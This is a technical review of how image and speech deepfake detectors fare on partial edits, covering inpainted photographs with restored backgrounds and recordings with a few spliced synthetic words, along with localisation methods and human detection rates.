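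The tests covered 14 published detectors and two commercial services, Hive Moderation and Sightengine, which were each tested on only 1,000 images. The table shows the five systems that did well on standard edits. Half of the test pictures are real, so a system that labeled every picture real would be 50% accurate.

| System | Accuracy, standard edits | Accuracy, exchanged edits | Standard edits caught | Exchanged edits caught |
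|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Corvi2023 | 94.2% | 55.4% | 89.0% | 11.4% |
| DDA | 97.6% | 58.4% | 97.9% | 19.5% |
| B-Free | 97.4% | 81.1% | 97.5% | 64.9% |
| Hive Moderation | 91.4% | 54.8% | 83.4% | 10.2% |
| Sightengine | 92.6% | 55.5% | 86.2% | 12.0% |

These systems don't flag pictures at random, even though their accuracy is only 55%. Hive flags about 0.6% of real photographs and 10% of exchanged edits, so it passes nearly everything, but the pictures it does flag are usually edited. An operator who checks only the flagged pictures would see nothing wrong. Lowering the threshold wouldn't help much, since Hive's AUC on exchanged edits is 0.58 and Corvi2023's is 0.52.

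The remaining 11 systems add less evidence. Six of them scored below 60% on standard edits, so they had little accuracy to lose. Their developers mostly built them for fully generated pictures. Nebioglu and colleagues report that the systems with the highest accuracy on standard edits also lost the most, with a rank correlation of 0.95. Part of that correlation is arithmetic, because a detector that starts at 50% can hardly fall.

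Common editing tools also produce pictures like the exchanged ones. Photoshop's Generative Fill keeps the original background, and two popular open-source tools offer this as an option, so many people with no intention of evading a detector must already be making such pictures. On unmodified output from these three tools, Corvi2023's accuracy was 57% to 58% and B-Free's was 82% to 83%, close to their results on the exchanged edits.

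### What the detectors respond to

The exchange might have caused detector errors for some other reason, such as an unusual mixture or a visible seam, so the researchers varied the generated content and the background separately. The table shows how often Corvi2023 flagged each kind of picture.

| Picture | Generated content | Background went through the autoencoder | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---:|
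| Real photograph | No | No | 1% |
| Real photograph passed through the autoencoder | No | Yes | 91% |
| Standard edit with the real content put back inside the mask | No | Yes | 88% |
| Standard edit | Yes | Yes | 89% |
| Exchanged edit | Yes | No | 11% |
| Edit by RePaint, a model that works directly on pixels | Yes | No | 10% |

Corvi2023 classifies an image almost entirely by its background rather than its generated content. Other detectors show the same tendency to different degrees. DDA flagged 94% of the real photographs that had only been through the autoencoder, and SPAI, the detector that responded most to content, still flagged 61%.

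Those 91% are correct if Corvi2023 is used to detect whether a generative model's decoder has processed the file, but they are mistakes if it is used to detect whether anything in the picture is made up.

Hiding the edit gave a similar result. Given only the background of each picture, Corvi2023 had an accuracy of 94.9% on standard edits, slightly better than with the full picture. Hive reached 86.6% and Sightengine 89.1%, a few points below their full-picture results. With exchanged backgrounds, all three fell to between 52% and 56%. No detector should be able to tell an exchanged background from the real one, because it is a copy, but another detector scored 61.5% on this test and SPAI scored 43.3%. Perhaps hiding the edit changed the real and the exchanged pictures in different ways.

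The seam between the region and the background doesn't explain the sharp drop in accuracy. The researchers tried seven ways of joining the two, including soft blending, and accuracy stayed between 53% and 62%. General damage to the picture doesn't explain the drop either. After blurring, JPEG compression or the addition of a bright spot, Hive's accuracy on standard edits remained above 88% and Sightengine's was about 70% or higher.

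Detection also depends on the size of the trace. FLUX.1, a newer model, stores 16 numbers per cell instead of four and alters the background less, and Corvi2023 caught its standard edits less reliably. Corvi2023's accuracy was 95% for Stable Diffusion 1.4, 92% for the later SDXL, 88% for FLUX.1 and 55% for RePaint, which leaves the background alone. This order fits the explanation, though four models are a small sample. If autoencoders keep improving, detectors that depend on this trace will get worse even on pictures that nobody has restored.

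The trace is still useful evidence about pictures generated entirely by a model. Pandey (2026), in *Déjà VAE*, trained a detector using only real photographs and copies of them passed through an autoencoder. On GenImage, a benchmark of fully generated pictures, it did as well as a detector trained on 162,000 generated images. But resizing a picture and saving it again as a JPEG, or blurring it mildly, lowered the detector's score by 19 to 27 percentage points. Websites routinely resize and recompress uploaded pictures, so the trace may be gone by the time anyone checks.

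### Small edits and large ones

B-Free looks like the exception, with 81.1% on exchanged edits. Its developers designed it to avoid misleading cues in training data, with particular attention to inpainting. The overall figure combines very different results for small and large edits. This table shows the share of edits B-Free caught.

| Share of the picture edited | Standard edits caught | Exchanged edits caught |
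|---|---:|---:|
| Under 5% | 95% | 51% |
| 10–20% | 98% | 65% |
| 20–40% | 99.5% | 90% |
| Over 40% | 100% | 99% |

About 76% of the edits cover a fifth of the picture or less, and B-Free caught 56% of these after the exchange. It caught about 96% of the larger ones and correctly passed 98% of real photographs. Together, these give an overall accuracy of

½ × 0.98 + ½ × (0.76 × 0.56 + 0.24 × 0.96) ≈ 0.82

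which matches the reported 81.1% apart from rounding. Nebioglu and colleagues describe the 56% as a collapse toward chance, but that is too harsh. It is the share of small edits caught, and B-Free flags only about 2% of real photographs. Someone who flagged 2% of pictures at random would catch 2% of the edits. B-Free clearly recognises something in the generated regions, although missing 44% of small edits is a serious weakness.

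The gap must come from the background, because it is still 44 points for edits under 5%, where the generated pixels are the same in both columns. Small edits are harder in general, but that can't explain the gap.

Other evidence on edit size is harder to interpret. In *Detecting Localized Deepfakes*, Pandolfini, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) trained detectors only on real and fully generated pictures, then tested them on 337,000 edited ones. Edits covering less than 5% of a picture were close to undetectable. Detection improved considerably above 20%, and at about 65% the best detector, based on the image model DINOv3, did as well as on fully generated pictures. Its AUC was 0.86 on BR-Gen, a collection with many large edits, but 0.52 on TGIF2, which extends the TGIF collection and contains mostly small edits.

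This suggests that detectors trained on generated pictures transfer well to large edits, which fits B-Free's results. But BR-Gen and TGIF2 also contain edits by different models. Edits by four of BR-Gen's generators cover 56% of the picture on average, while edits by FLUX.1 and Adobe Firefly average 5.5%. Edits by Stable Diffusion 2 are also small, at 9.8%, but the DINOv3 detector had an AUC of 0.67 on them, compared with 0.41 to 0.45 for the FLUX.1 models. So some of the apparent effect of size is probably due to the generator.

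The same study indirectly supports the shortcut explanation. The DINOv3 detector had AUCs of 0.96 and 0.92 on pictures that Stable Diffusion 2 and SDXL, respectively, had fully regenerated, even though most of the edits were small. Its AUC was only 0.69 on the whole TGIF collection, which also includes pasted edits.

### Training on exchanged pictures

The obvious fix is to add exchanged pictures to the training data, so that the background trace no longer predicts the label. Nebioglu and colleagues tried this by training EfficientNet, a common image network, on different mixtures of standard and exchanged edits. The table shows accuracy averaged over five training runs. The unseen editor is FLUX.1, which made none of the training pictures.

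| Training mixture (standard : exchanged) | Standard edits | Exchanged edits | Exchanged edits, unseen editor |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 : 0 | 95.2% | 56.7% | 54.1% |
| 50 : 50 | 88.8% | 68.1% | 57.8% |
| 25 : 75 | 86.6% | 69.4% | 58.6% |

With the even mixture, the detector scores 11 points higher on exchanged edits and six points lower on standard ones, which is a reasonable trade. But it still gets nearly a third of the exchanged test wrong, and with an unfamiliar editor it is not much better than chance.

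More data of the same kind would improve accuracy slowly. Accuracy rose by 7.5 points for each tenfold increase in data. If that trend continued, getting from 69% to 90% would take more than 500 times as many pictures.

Starting from B-Free gave better results but a similar pattern. Further training on exchanged edits raised its accuracy on them from 81.1% to 84.7%, and the share of small edits it caught from 56% to 65%. Further training on standard edits lowered its accuracy on exchanged ones to 62.8%. A developer who adds ordinary inpainted pictures to a training set to cover more kinds of edit could therefore make a good detector less accurate on exchanged edits.

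The figures for unfamiliar editors should be read with some caution. The original B-Free scored 54.9% on exchanged FLUX.1 edits in this experiment, but 78.2% elsewhere in the same study on pictures described the same way. The two tests presumably used different pictures, perhaps with edits of different sizes.

Training on exchanged pictures also made the networks' saliency maps match the edited regions slightly better. These maps estimate how much each part of a picture contributed to the verdict. The researchers compared the highlighted area with the true mask using intersection over union (IoU), the area the two share divided by the area they cover together. On exchanged edits, EfficientNet's average IoU rose from 0.476 to 0.486. These networks were trained only to classify pictures as edited or not, so we can infer little from the experiment about what training them to locate edits could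 achieve.

It may do better than this, because another EfficientNet, trained on crops of the edited area, classified 88.7% of new crops correctly. The generated region is therefore recognisable when it fills the frame, although it also came out of the decoder and may carry the decoder's trace. The remaining problem is to find the region in a large, genuine picture.

### A lower ceiling on accuracy

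Nebioglu and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for why the exchange makes edits harder to detect. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, here those of real and edited pictures. The divergence splits into a part for the background and a part for the edited area given its background:

D(picture) = D + average D(edited area, given the background)

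Restoring the original background reduces the background part to zero. The total then falls, provided any increase in the part for the edited area is smaller than this reduction. The researchers find that this condition holds for edits covering up to about 80% of the picture, a range that includes 99% of their benchmark.

On a test with equal numbers of real and edited pictures, the accuracy A of the best possible detector satisfies

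A ≤ ½ + √(D/8)

If D fell from 0.5 to 0.08, the upper limit on accuracy would fall from 75% to 60%, so no detector could be more than 60% accurate after the exchange. But if D fell from 50 to 10, the limit would fall from 300% to 162%, which wouldn't constrain any detector because both values are above 100%. The argument therefore shows that the limit falls, but not that it is below 100% or that the best possible detector does worse after the exchange.

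The proviso about the edited area matters here because the exchange creates a new clue. A standard edit passes the whole picture through the same decoder, but after an exchange the background still has its camera noise, which doesn't match the generated region.

### Finding the gap in the camera noise

Every camera sensor has tiny fixed differences in sensitivity between its pixels, which leave the same faint pattern in every photograph it takes. Nebioglu and colleagues measured this pattern in the unedited area of inpainted photographs. Standard inpainting destroyed the pattern there, and exchanging the inpainted pixels in that area for the originals restored it exactly. They conclude that forensic methods based on this pattern can detect standard inpainting but fail when the original pixels have been put back.

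That is true of a test for whether the camera's pattern is present in the picture, but it needn't be true of a test for places where the noise is inconsistent. The second test relies on the gap that a pasted region leaves in an otherwise intact pattern, and there is no such gap if the decoder has wiped the pattern from the entire picture.

*TGIF2* (Mareen, Karageorgiou and colleagues, 2026) uses both kinds of edit to test eight localisers, which are programs that mark manipulated pixels. The researchers made 271,788 edited pictures from 3,124 photographs and saved many of the edits in both a pasted and a fully regenerated version. They scored the localisers by F1, which penalises both missed pixels and wrongly marked ones. If an edit covers 1,000 pixels and a localiser marks 1,000, of which 800 are correct, F1 is 0.8. The table shows the three best localisers for pasted edits.

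| Localiser | Pasted edits | Fully regenerated pictures |
|---|---:|---:|
| CAT-Net | 0.89 | 0.02 |
| TruFor | 0.75 | 0.14 |
| MMFusion | 0.64 | 0.13 |

TruFor relies partly on camera noise, and it does far better on pictures where that noise survives. Pasted edits have the same structure as the exchanged pictures on which most whole-picture detectors failed, so the exchange doesn't make an edit undetectable. But none of these three localisers was among the 16 systems in the exchange study, and no one seems to have run them on its pictures. The F1 scores come only from manipulated pictures, so they don't measure how often a localiser would wrongly mark part of a genuine photograph.

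Whole-picture detectors do better on regenerated pictures than on pasted edits, the opposite of localisers. B-Free had an AUC of 1.00 or very close to it on pictures regenerated with Stable Diffusion 2 and SDXL, and 0.77 to 0.88 on those regenerated with FLUX.1. Mareen and colleagues left pasted edits out of that comparison because whole-picture detectors consistently miss them. Unless the file carries a signed edit history, an operator can't know in advance which kind of tool someone used, so they would need to run both a whole-picture detector and a localiser and accept the false alarms of both.

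Even a pasted edit can lose its traces later. Enlarging the pictures with an AI upscaler and shrinking them back to their original size lowered CAT-Net's F1 from 0.87 to 0.07 and TruFor's from 0.78 to about 0.2. Ordinary resizing by the same factors lowered the scores much less. An upscaler redraws the fine detail of the whole picture, much as an inpainting model's decoder does. People also use upscalers for innocent reasons.

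### Localising edits in regenerated pictures

Localisers can learn to handle regenerated pictures if they are trained on them. Further training of this kind raised MMFusion's F1 on regenerated pictures from 0.13 to 0.74. The improvement didn't carry over well to other generators. A version trained only on FLUX.1 edits of objects scored between 0.78 and 0.89 on new edits of the same kind, but 0.20 on SDXL and 0.10 on Stable Diffusion 2.

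Some of these localisers had also learned a new shortcut. They marked whatever object stood out, which could work well in training because the edits there usually replaced a whole object. In one test picture, the edit had altered a sign in the background, but a retrained TruFor marked a tennis racket. Adding edits in randomly placed rectangles to the training data reduced this bias, usually without making the localisers worse at locating object edits.

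Better training data doesn't replace the lost camera noise, so Giakoumoglou and Papadopoulos (2026), in *DiffusionPrint*, looked for another signal. They trained a small network on pairs of patches, each 64 by 64 pixels:

- For real photographs, a pair consists of a patch and a copy of it that has been through a generator's autoencoder. The network learns to give both nearly the same embedding, and so to ignore the autoencoder trace.
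- For generated pictures, a pair consists of a patch and the content that the same generator produces when it fills in that spot again. The network learns what the two have in common, which is the generator's own fingerprint.

If a is the embedding of a patch, p that of its partner, and n₁ to n₅₁₂ those of the 512 most similar patches of the opposite kind, the loss is

−log [ exp(a · p / τ) / (exp(a · p / τ) + Σⱼ exp(a · nⱼ / τ)) ]

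with τ = 0.07. The loss is small when a patch is much closer to its partner than to any of the 512 others. Choosing the most similar patches makes the network concentrate on generated areas that look real and real areas that look generated.

The researchers then gave TruFor this signal in place of its camera-noise signal and trained the rest of TruFor on regenerated pictures. F1 rose from 0.46 to 0.74 on random rectangles edited by one FLUX.1 model, but only from 0.23 to 0.25 on those edited by Stable Diffusion 2.1. With a fingerprint network trained without FLUX.1 pictures, F1 on the FLUX.1 edits was still 0.68. This is encouraging, but it wasn't a test of a completely unfamiliar generator, because the rest of TruFor had trained on FLUX.1 edits. All these results are for regenerated pictures. The researchers leave for future work a system that combines the fingerprint with camera noise to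 handle pasted edits as well.

Small edits remain difficult for localisers too. *Order within Chaos* (2026) measures the IoU of a new localiser called FLAME, which is the area shared by the marked and edited regions divided by the total area they cover. FLAME's IoU was 0.74 for edits covering more than 30% of a picture, 0.61 for those between 5% and 30%, and 0.38 for those below 5%. An IoU of 0.38 may be enough to direct a human examiner to the right spot, but not to establish exactly what someone changed.

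Plausible edits are also harder to find than strange ones. *Can You Find the Edit When Nothing Looks Wrong?* (2026) tested nine localisers on pairs of edits, one that fits the scene and one that looks out of place, and the localisers generally did worse on the edit that fits. They evidently rely partly on odd content, which a careful forger would avoid.

Some newer editing tools take only a written instruction, with no mask, which makes the edited area hard to define and find. *PromptForge-350k* (2026) describes tools that alter pixels all over the picture and sometimes crop it slightly. It therefore builds its training set by realigning each edited picture with the original and estimating the edited area by comparing their content at each point. *Less Supervision, Better Generalization* (2026) adds that a change of lighting or texture may have no clear boundary, so there would be no single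 correct mask for a localiser to predict.

### What people notice

Nebioglu and colleagues showed 153 people in ten countries photographs one at a time, without a time limit, and asked whether each was real or edited. The participants recognised 63.8% of standard edits and 56.2% of exchanged ones. They also mistook 28.4% of real photographs for edited ones.

The researchers describe 56.2% as close to guessing. As with B-Free, that comparison leaves out false alarms. Participants were about twice as likely to call an exchanged picture edited as they were to call a real one edited. d′, a standard measure of discrimination that accounts for false alarms, fell from 0.92 to 0.73, where 0 means no ability to tell edited pictures from real ones. Participants were weak at detecting both kinds of edit and somewhat weaker at detecting exchanged ones.

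Most of the difference came from faces. When the edit was outside the face, participants recognised 70.6% of standard edits in portraits and 55.1% of exchanged ones. In pictures of rooms without people, they recognised 57.9% and 57.3%. The autoencoder slightly distorts faces even when the mask doesn't touch them. People are sensitive to faces, so some participants were probably responding to the distorted face rather than the edit.

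## Speech recordings with a few synthetic words

A forger can change what a speaker appears to say by synthesising a single word and leaving the rest of the recording alone. Editing tools already offer this kind of edit so that people can correct their own recordings without speaking them again, as Zhang and colleagues noted in 2022. The synthetic part of the spliced recording is usually very small, and most detectors give the whole file one score, as they do for any other recording.

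### How averaging hides a short fake

A typical speech detector divides a recording into frames, often 20 milliseconds apart, and computes a list of features for each one. It then pools these lists into a single embedding, from which a final layer computes the score. If the pooling is a plain average and the final layer is linear, the file's score is simply the average of the scores its frames would get separately:

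s = (1/M) Σₘ w · hₘ

Here M is the number of frames, hₘ holds the features of frame m, and w holds the weights of the final layer.

Take a five-second recording with 250 frames, 25 of which belong to a synthetic word lasting half a second. Suppose the detector recognises the word perfectly well, scoring its frames at 0.95 and the genuine frames at 0.02. The file's score is then

(25 × 0.95 + 225 × 0.02) / 250 = 0.113

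The recording scores well below a threshold of 0.5. Synthetic speech would have to fill about 52% of it for the classifier to flag it. In a one-minute recording, the same half-second word would raise the score only from 0.02 to 0.028.

The maximum frame score is still 0.95, so a detector could instead judge the file by its most suspicious frame. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *An Initial Investigation for Detecting Partially Spoofed Audio*, suggest this as one option, on the reasoning that one fake segment makes the whole recording fake. But every frame is then another chance of a false alarm. If each genuine frame has a 0.1% chance of scoring above the threshold, and the frames are independent, the chance that at least one of 250 does so is

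1 − 0.999²⁵⁰ ≈ 22%

The false alarm rate for a one-minute recording is 95%. To keep the rate at 1% for a five-second file, the detector can flag no more than about one in 25,000 genuine frames.

Real frames aren't independent, because neighbouring frames contain much of the same sound. If errors always came in blocks of ten frames, the rate for five seconds would be about 2.5% instead of 22%. Scoring a recording by its most suspicious segment still gives noticeably more errors in practice. In a 2022 comparison by Zhang and colleagues, an older detector that pooled its frames had an equal error rate (EER) of 6.3% on partly fake recordings, and a related version that used the most suspicious segment had 7.7%. The two also differed in their training labels, so the choice of score may not explain the whole gap.

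Averaging can also work, because the features that a network averages aren't probabilities capped at 1, and training can make a synthetic frame count for far more than a genuine one. If genuine frames contributed −1 each and synthetic frames +20, the same recording would average +1.1, which is on the synthetic side of zero. But nothing in training favors such lopsided values when every fake in the training data is entirely synthetic.

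### PartialSpoof

Zhang and colleagues built the first version of PartialSpoof in 2021 to find out what happens to such networks. They started from ASVspoof 2019, a standard collection of genuine recordings and wholly synthetic ones made by 17 speech synthesis and voice conversion systems. A program found stretches of speech and replaced some of them with stretches of similar length in the same speaker's voice, putting synthetic speech into genuine recordings and genuine speech into synthetic ones. It made the joins in the pauses. The 2022 version added labels for segments from 20 to 640 milliseconds long.

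The table gives EERs for whole recordings. The 2021 detector used hand-designed sound features, and the 2022 detector used wav2vec 2.0, a large network pretrained on unlabelled speech.

| Detector | Training fakes | EER, wholly synthetic | EER, partly synthetic |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 2021 | Wholly synthetic | 2.65% | 15.96% |
| 2021 | Partly synthetic | 5.38% | 6.19% |
| 2022 | Wholly synthetic | 0.83% | 14.19% |
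| 2022 | Partly synthetic, one label per file | 0.77% | 0.64% |
| 2022 | Partly synthetic, labels for segments too | 0.90% | 0.49% |

The better network cut errors on wholly synthetic speech by two thirds but barely reduced errors on partial fakes. Changing the training data did help with partial fakes, although the 2022 detector still pools its features into one embedding. In the 2021 experiments, the detector trained on wholly synthetic speech got worse as the synthetic share of a recording fell, while the one trained on partial fakes stayed about equally accurate.

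The EER of 0.49% does not show that the problem is solved, because the training and test recordings were made by the same process, with the same kind of join. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that their program did not account for meaning, so the recordings only approximate what a forger would make. In 2022 they found that short segments without a join were much harder to classify than segments with one, at least when the test included unfamiliar synthesis systems, so the detector had evidently learned something about joins as well as about synthetic speech.

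### Fakes with altered meanings

*LlamaPartialSpoof* (Luong, Li and colleagues, 2024) is a test closer to real disinformation. The researchers used the language model Llama 3 to rewrite 5,577 sentences from recorded audiobooks, for example by changing a pronoun or reversing the meaning. They generated speech for the new sentences with six speech synthesis systems and inserted only the changed words into the original recordings. The average synthetic segment lasts 0.95 seconds. The collection also includes wholly synthetic versions of the sentences.

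*Benchmarking Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (Selvarajan, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed recent results on this collection. Neural Defend sells the ARCAS 290M detector, and its own staff ran it on all 140,616 recordings without further training. The shares in the second column are calculated from their counts.

| Synthetic share of the recording | Share of all fakes in the test | Caught at the default threshold | EER |
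|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All of it | 26% | 99.97% | 0.02% |
| 50% or more | 43% | 95.08% | 1.75% |
| 25–50% | 19% | 65.17% | 6.62% |
| 10–25% | 8% | 26.73% | 12.89% |
| Under 10% | 4% | 4.00% | 22.61% |

These figures come from the developer, which would have a commercial reason to hide the last two rows. Those rows are therefore more believable than the paper's favourable comparisons with competitors. Selvarajan and colleagues attribute the decline to dilution, with the real speech in a file outweighing a short fake phrase. They don't describe how the product pools its frames, but the results fit that explanation.

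The mix of recordings partly explains how the overall EER can be 5.61% despite a 4% detection rate. More than two thirds of the fakes are at least half synthetic, and only 4% are in the hardest group. At the default threshold the detector catches 81% of all fakes, but it would catch only 58% if the five groups were equally common.

The other part is the threshold. At its default setting, the detector misses 18.5% of fakes and flags none of the 10,573 genuine recordings. The EER is measured at a lower threshold, where the detector misses 5.61% of fakes and flags 5.61% of genuine recordings, or about one in 18. The missed fakes have a median score of 0.04, but most genuine recordings must score even lower. In the worked example, the score of 0.113 is likewise far below 0.5 but well above the 0.02 of a clean recording.

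Selvarajan and colleagues' own figures show that moving to the EER threshold would recover about 70% of these misses across LlamaPartialSpoof as a whole, which contradicts their claim that changing the threshold would not recover them. The claim is more accurate for fakes that are under 10% synthetic. A threshold that flags 22.6% of genuine recordings would still miss 22.6% of these fakes, and the overall EER threshold would miss at least that share.

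ARCAS did raise false alarms on HQ-MPSD, a collection of partial fakes in eight languages, where it flagged 22.3% of genuine Polish recordings. It caught 83% of the clean partial fakes in that collection, 61% of those with added room echo, and 56% of those with both echo and background noise.

A further test used PartialEdit, in which a speech editor generates one word and pastes it into a real recording. ARCAS caught 31% of edits made with one editor and 37% of those made with another. It caught 100% when the whole file had also gone through the editor's codec, which compresses and rebuilds the sound. The edited words were the same in both versions, so the detector was responding mostly to the codec's trace across the file. Image detectors showed the same weakness when they flagged inpainted photographs by their backgrounds. PartialEdit contains no genuine recordings passed through the codec,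 so it can't be used to test whether ARCAS would flag those too.

### Moving between collections

Detectors trained on one collection of partial fakes often fail on another. Luong and colleagues trained the multi-resolution detector from PartialSpoof on different collections. When trained on Half-Truth, a Chinese collection, it had an EER of 0.02% on new Half-Truth recordings but 57% on LlamaPartialSpoof, which is worse than guessing. When trained on the audio of AV-Deepfake1M, a large set of manipulated videos, it had an EER of 0.02% on new recordings from that set and 52% on LlamaPartialSpoof. Training on PartialSpoof gave the lowest EER on LlamaPartialSpoof, 24.5%, but adding the other two collections raised it to 31.9%.

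In *Spoof Localization as Boundary Regression*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested systems on the harder task of finding the synthetic parts. They report EERs for 20-millisecond frames, so their results aren't comparable with ARCAS's 5.61%, which is for whole files. This table covers genuine and partly synthetic recordings from LlamaPartialSpoof. All four systems were trained first on PartialSpoof and then on part of LlamaPartialSpoof.

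| System | EER before further training | EER after |
|---|---:|---:|
| Multi-resolution detector from PartialSpoof | 32.8% | 10.3% |
| CFPRF, which refines rough guesses about the fake region | 35.0% | 8.7% |
| Xiao and colleagues, scoring frames | 24.5% | 2.0% |
| Xiao and colleagues, predicting boundaries | 26.1% | 1.7% |

With wholly synthetic recordings included, the errors ranged from 24% to 45% before the further training and from 0.6% to 10% after it. The synthetic words therefore do leave evidence, and the networks can find it once they have labelled examples from the same synthesis systems and joining methods. A court or newsroom that receives an anonymous recording won't have such examples, so the first column is the better guide to how these four systems would perform there.

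### Joins between genuine recordings

Detectors may transfer poorly partly because they learn to detect the joins. In Luong and colleagues' tests, the detector trained on PartialSpoof had an EER of 15% on crossfaded partial fakes and 32% on wholly synthetic recordings by the same six synthesis systems, which contain far more synthetic speech but no joins. Among the partial fakes, its error was lowest, at 11%, when about half the words were fake. It rose to 23% when fewer than a fifth were fake, and to 19% when more than four fifths were. Dilution of the synthetic speech can explain the higher error when few words were fake, but not when most were.

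A classifier that relies on joins also produces false alarms, because people often edit genuine recordings. A radio producer who cuts out a cough creates a join without adding any synthetic speech. A test of only unedited recordings and recordings with synthetic insertions can't reveal this problem, because every join in it comes from an insertion.

Su, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Anchors and Editing Sensitivity in Partial Speech Spoofing*, added the missing control by inserting 400 milliseconds of the same speaker's voice, either genuine or synthetic, into genuine recordings. Both versions contain joins, but only one contains synthetic speech. The 500 cases came from 48 speakers who were not in the training data. The detector was a small network that scored 20-millisecond frames using features from WavLM, a large speech model whose weights stayed fixed.

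The researchers trained it once on PartialSpoof alone and once with added examples of both kinds of join, some of them smoothed. They set thresholds where the two error rates were equal on separate development recordings. At those thresholds, training on joins cut false alarms on the genuine insertions from 25.6% to 5.5% but raised misses of synthetic content from 9.0% to 22.3%. The misses exclude the 60 milliseconds around each join, so they measure whether the detector recognises the synthetic speech itself.

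The next table adds two other thresholds. To isolate the effect of editing, the false alarm column subtracts the false alarms on unedited speech.

| Threshold on development data | Trained on joins | Extra false alarms from a genuine join | Synthetic content missed |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Equal error rates | No | 22.7 points | 9.0% |
| Equal error rates | Yes | 3.1 points | 22.3% |
| 5% false alarms | No | 21.6 points | 9.9% |
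| 5% false alarms | Yes | 2.9 points | 23.2% |
| 1% false alarms | No | 8.5 points | 33.9% |
| 1% false alarms | Yes | 1.1 points | 35.0% |

At the strictest threshold, misses rose by 1.1 points with the extra training, with an uncertainty interval from −2.4 to +4.8. Su and colleagues conclude that this establishes neither an increase nor equality. The miss rate is still a concern, because the detector missed a third of the synthetic content even without the extra training. But for an operator who needs this threshold anyway, the extra training greatly reduces false alarms on harmless edits, with probably only a small increase in misses.

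The rise in misses at the looser thresholds looks worse than it is. At the equal-error threshold, the detector trained on joins has fewer extra false alarms (3.1 points against 8.5) and fewer misses (22.3% against 33.9%) than the detector without this training has at the strictest threshold, though it may flag more unedited speech. Training on joins lowered the scores of both kinds of insertion, but lowered the genuine ones more, and the AUC for telling the two apart rose from 0.905 to 0.935. Someone who retrains a detector this way should therefore choose a new threshold.

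A follow-up with 200 cases from LlamaPartialSpoof recordings gives clearer evidence that training on joins reduces false alarms than that it increases misses. At the 5% threshold, the training reduced the extra false alarms by 3.8 points. Misses rose by 4.6 points, but the interval runs from −3.2 to +11.9, so the rise could be chance. All the insertions in the main test were 400 milliseconds long. The researchers also caution that their comparison doesn't identify which trace in the sound causes the errors. With the joins smoothed over 50 milliseconds, the detector that hadn't been trained on joins missed slightly less synthetic content, so it can't be responding only to abrupt edges.

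A detector trained to ignore joins between pieces of real speech will also ignore the join left when someone cuts "not" out of a real sentence. The edited recording is misleading but contains no synthetic speech. Detecting that kind of edit is a separate task, for which the join is the right evidence.

### Finding the synthetic words

When only 4% of a file is synthetic, a system needs to be able to locate the suspicious part. Splitting a whole-file detector's score into segment scores works badly. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues did this for one detector, using 160-millisecond segments, and got an equal error rate (EER) of 40%, compared with 16% for a similar network trained on segment labels.

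Most localisers classify frames, so their accuracy depends on the length of a frame, as Xiao and colleagues explain. Suppose a synthetic word runs from 1.013 to 1.407 seconds. With 20-millisecond frames, the first affected frame starts at 1.000 seconds and the last ends at 1.420. Each of these two frames contains only 7 milliseconds of synthetic speech, but the usual labels mark them as entirely synthetic. The labelled word is therefore 26 milliseconds longer than the real one, and even a network that reproduced its labels perfectly would misplace both ends of the word.

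Their alternative predicts the boundaries directly. At each position t in the recording, the network estimates how many steps back the synthetic interval began and how many steps ahead it will end, along with a score for the interval. Apart from a small constant offset, the predicted times are

start = Δ (t − dₛ + rₛ) q

end = Δ (t + dₑ + rₑ) q

where Δ is 20 milliseconds, q is the step size in frames, the two d values are distances, and the two r values are small corrections of at most half a step. The network works at six step sizes, from 20 to 640 milliseconds, so that it can handle both short and long intervals.

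The network computes a distance by assigning a probability to each nearby position and taking the average distance, weighted by those probabilities. If the positions 9 and 10 steps back each get a probability of one half, then dₛ = 9.5. At position 60, with a step of one frame and a correction of 0.15, the predicted start is 20 × (60 − 9.5 + 0.15) = 1,013 milliseconds, a time that a frame classifier cannot output.

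On PartialSpoof, the boundary method found 94.5% of the synthetic intervals, counting an interval as found if its intersection over union with the predicted one was at least 0.5. The average error was about 9 milliseconds at each end. A frame classifier within the same network found 78.9%, with average errors of 14 and 18 milliseconds at the two ends. This precision depends on testing with material that resembles the training data, though. Before further training, the boundary method had an EER of 26% on LlamaPartialSpoof, slightly worse than the frame classifier's.

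The boundary errors also revealed wrong labels in PartialEdit, where the predicted end times were off by much more than the predicted start times. Xiao and colleagues compared the edited files with their originals and found that the published start times were right in 92% of cases, but the end times in only 37%. When they corrected the labels and retrained the multi-resolution detector, its EER fell from 7.4% to 0.5%, so most of the earlier error came from the wrong labels.

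Forgers usually replace words, so a detector might score whole words or individual speech sounds (phones) instead of frames. Su and colleagues compared all three on PartialSpoof.

| Unit scored | Frame EER | Marked regions that were correct | Synthetic segments under 100 ms found |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Frames | 11.1% | 47% | 61% |
| Phones | 11.2% | 58% | 16% |
| Words | 12.5% | 61% | 12% |

The larger units marked fewer false regions but missed most of the very short fakes, because they average the evidence within each unit, which is dilution again on the scale of a word. The frame EER hardly changed because very short segments contain few frames, so a developer who looked only at that figure would not notice the missed fakes.

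Negroni and colleagues measure the forensic similarity between two clips, which offers another way to find an insertion if the clips are segments of one recording. Five seconds of audio cut into ten segments gives 45 pairs. If nine segments have a similarity of 0.8 to each other and the tenth has a similarity of 0.3 to each of them, the tenth averages 0.3 and the others about 0.74. The tenth segment stands out even if the system that synthesised it is new, because it is compared with the rest of the recording.

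The segments have to be long enough to give reliable embeddings and short enough that genuine speech doesn't dilute the fake. A synthetic word that straddles two segments will make both look only slightly unusual. A genuine insertion recorded in another room might also stand out, so this approach needs the same control that Su and colleagues used.

Comparing the voices within a recording could catch at least one kind of fake that current detectors handle poorly. One of the six synthesis systems in LlamaPartialSpoof, LJ JETS, can't clone voices and always produces the same woman's voice, so its words appear in the wrong voice in the middle of other people's sentences. Yet Luong and colleagues' detector trained on PartialSpoof had its second-highest error on these partial fakes, and ARCAS caught a smaller share of fakes from LJ JETS than from any other system. Luong and colleagues infer that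 detectors don't check whether the speaker stays the same.

### What listeners notice

A listener might well notice a stranger's voice in the middle of a sentence, but a good clone of the speaker's own voice would probably be harder to notice. Selvarajan and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Nicolas Müller and Wei Herng Choong in which listeners recognised current synthetic speech as fake about 69% of the time. That figure doesn't cover recordings with only a few synthetic words, and it doesn't show how often the listeners mistook genuine speech for fake.

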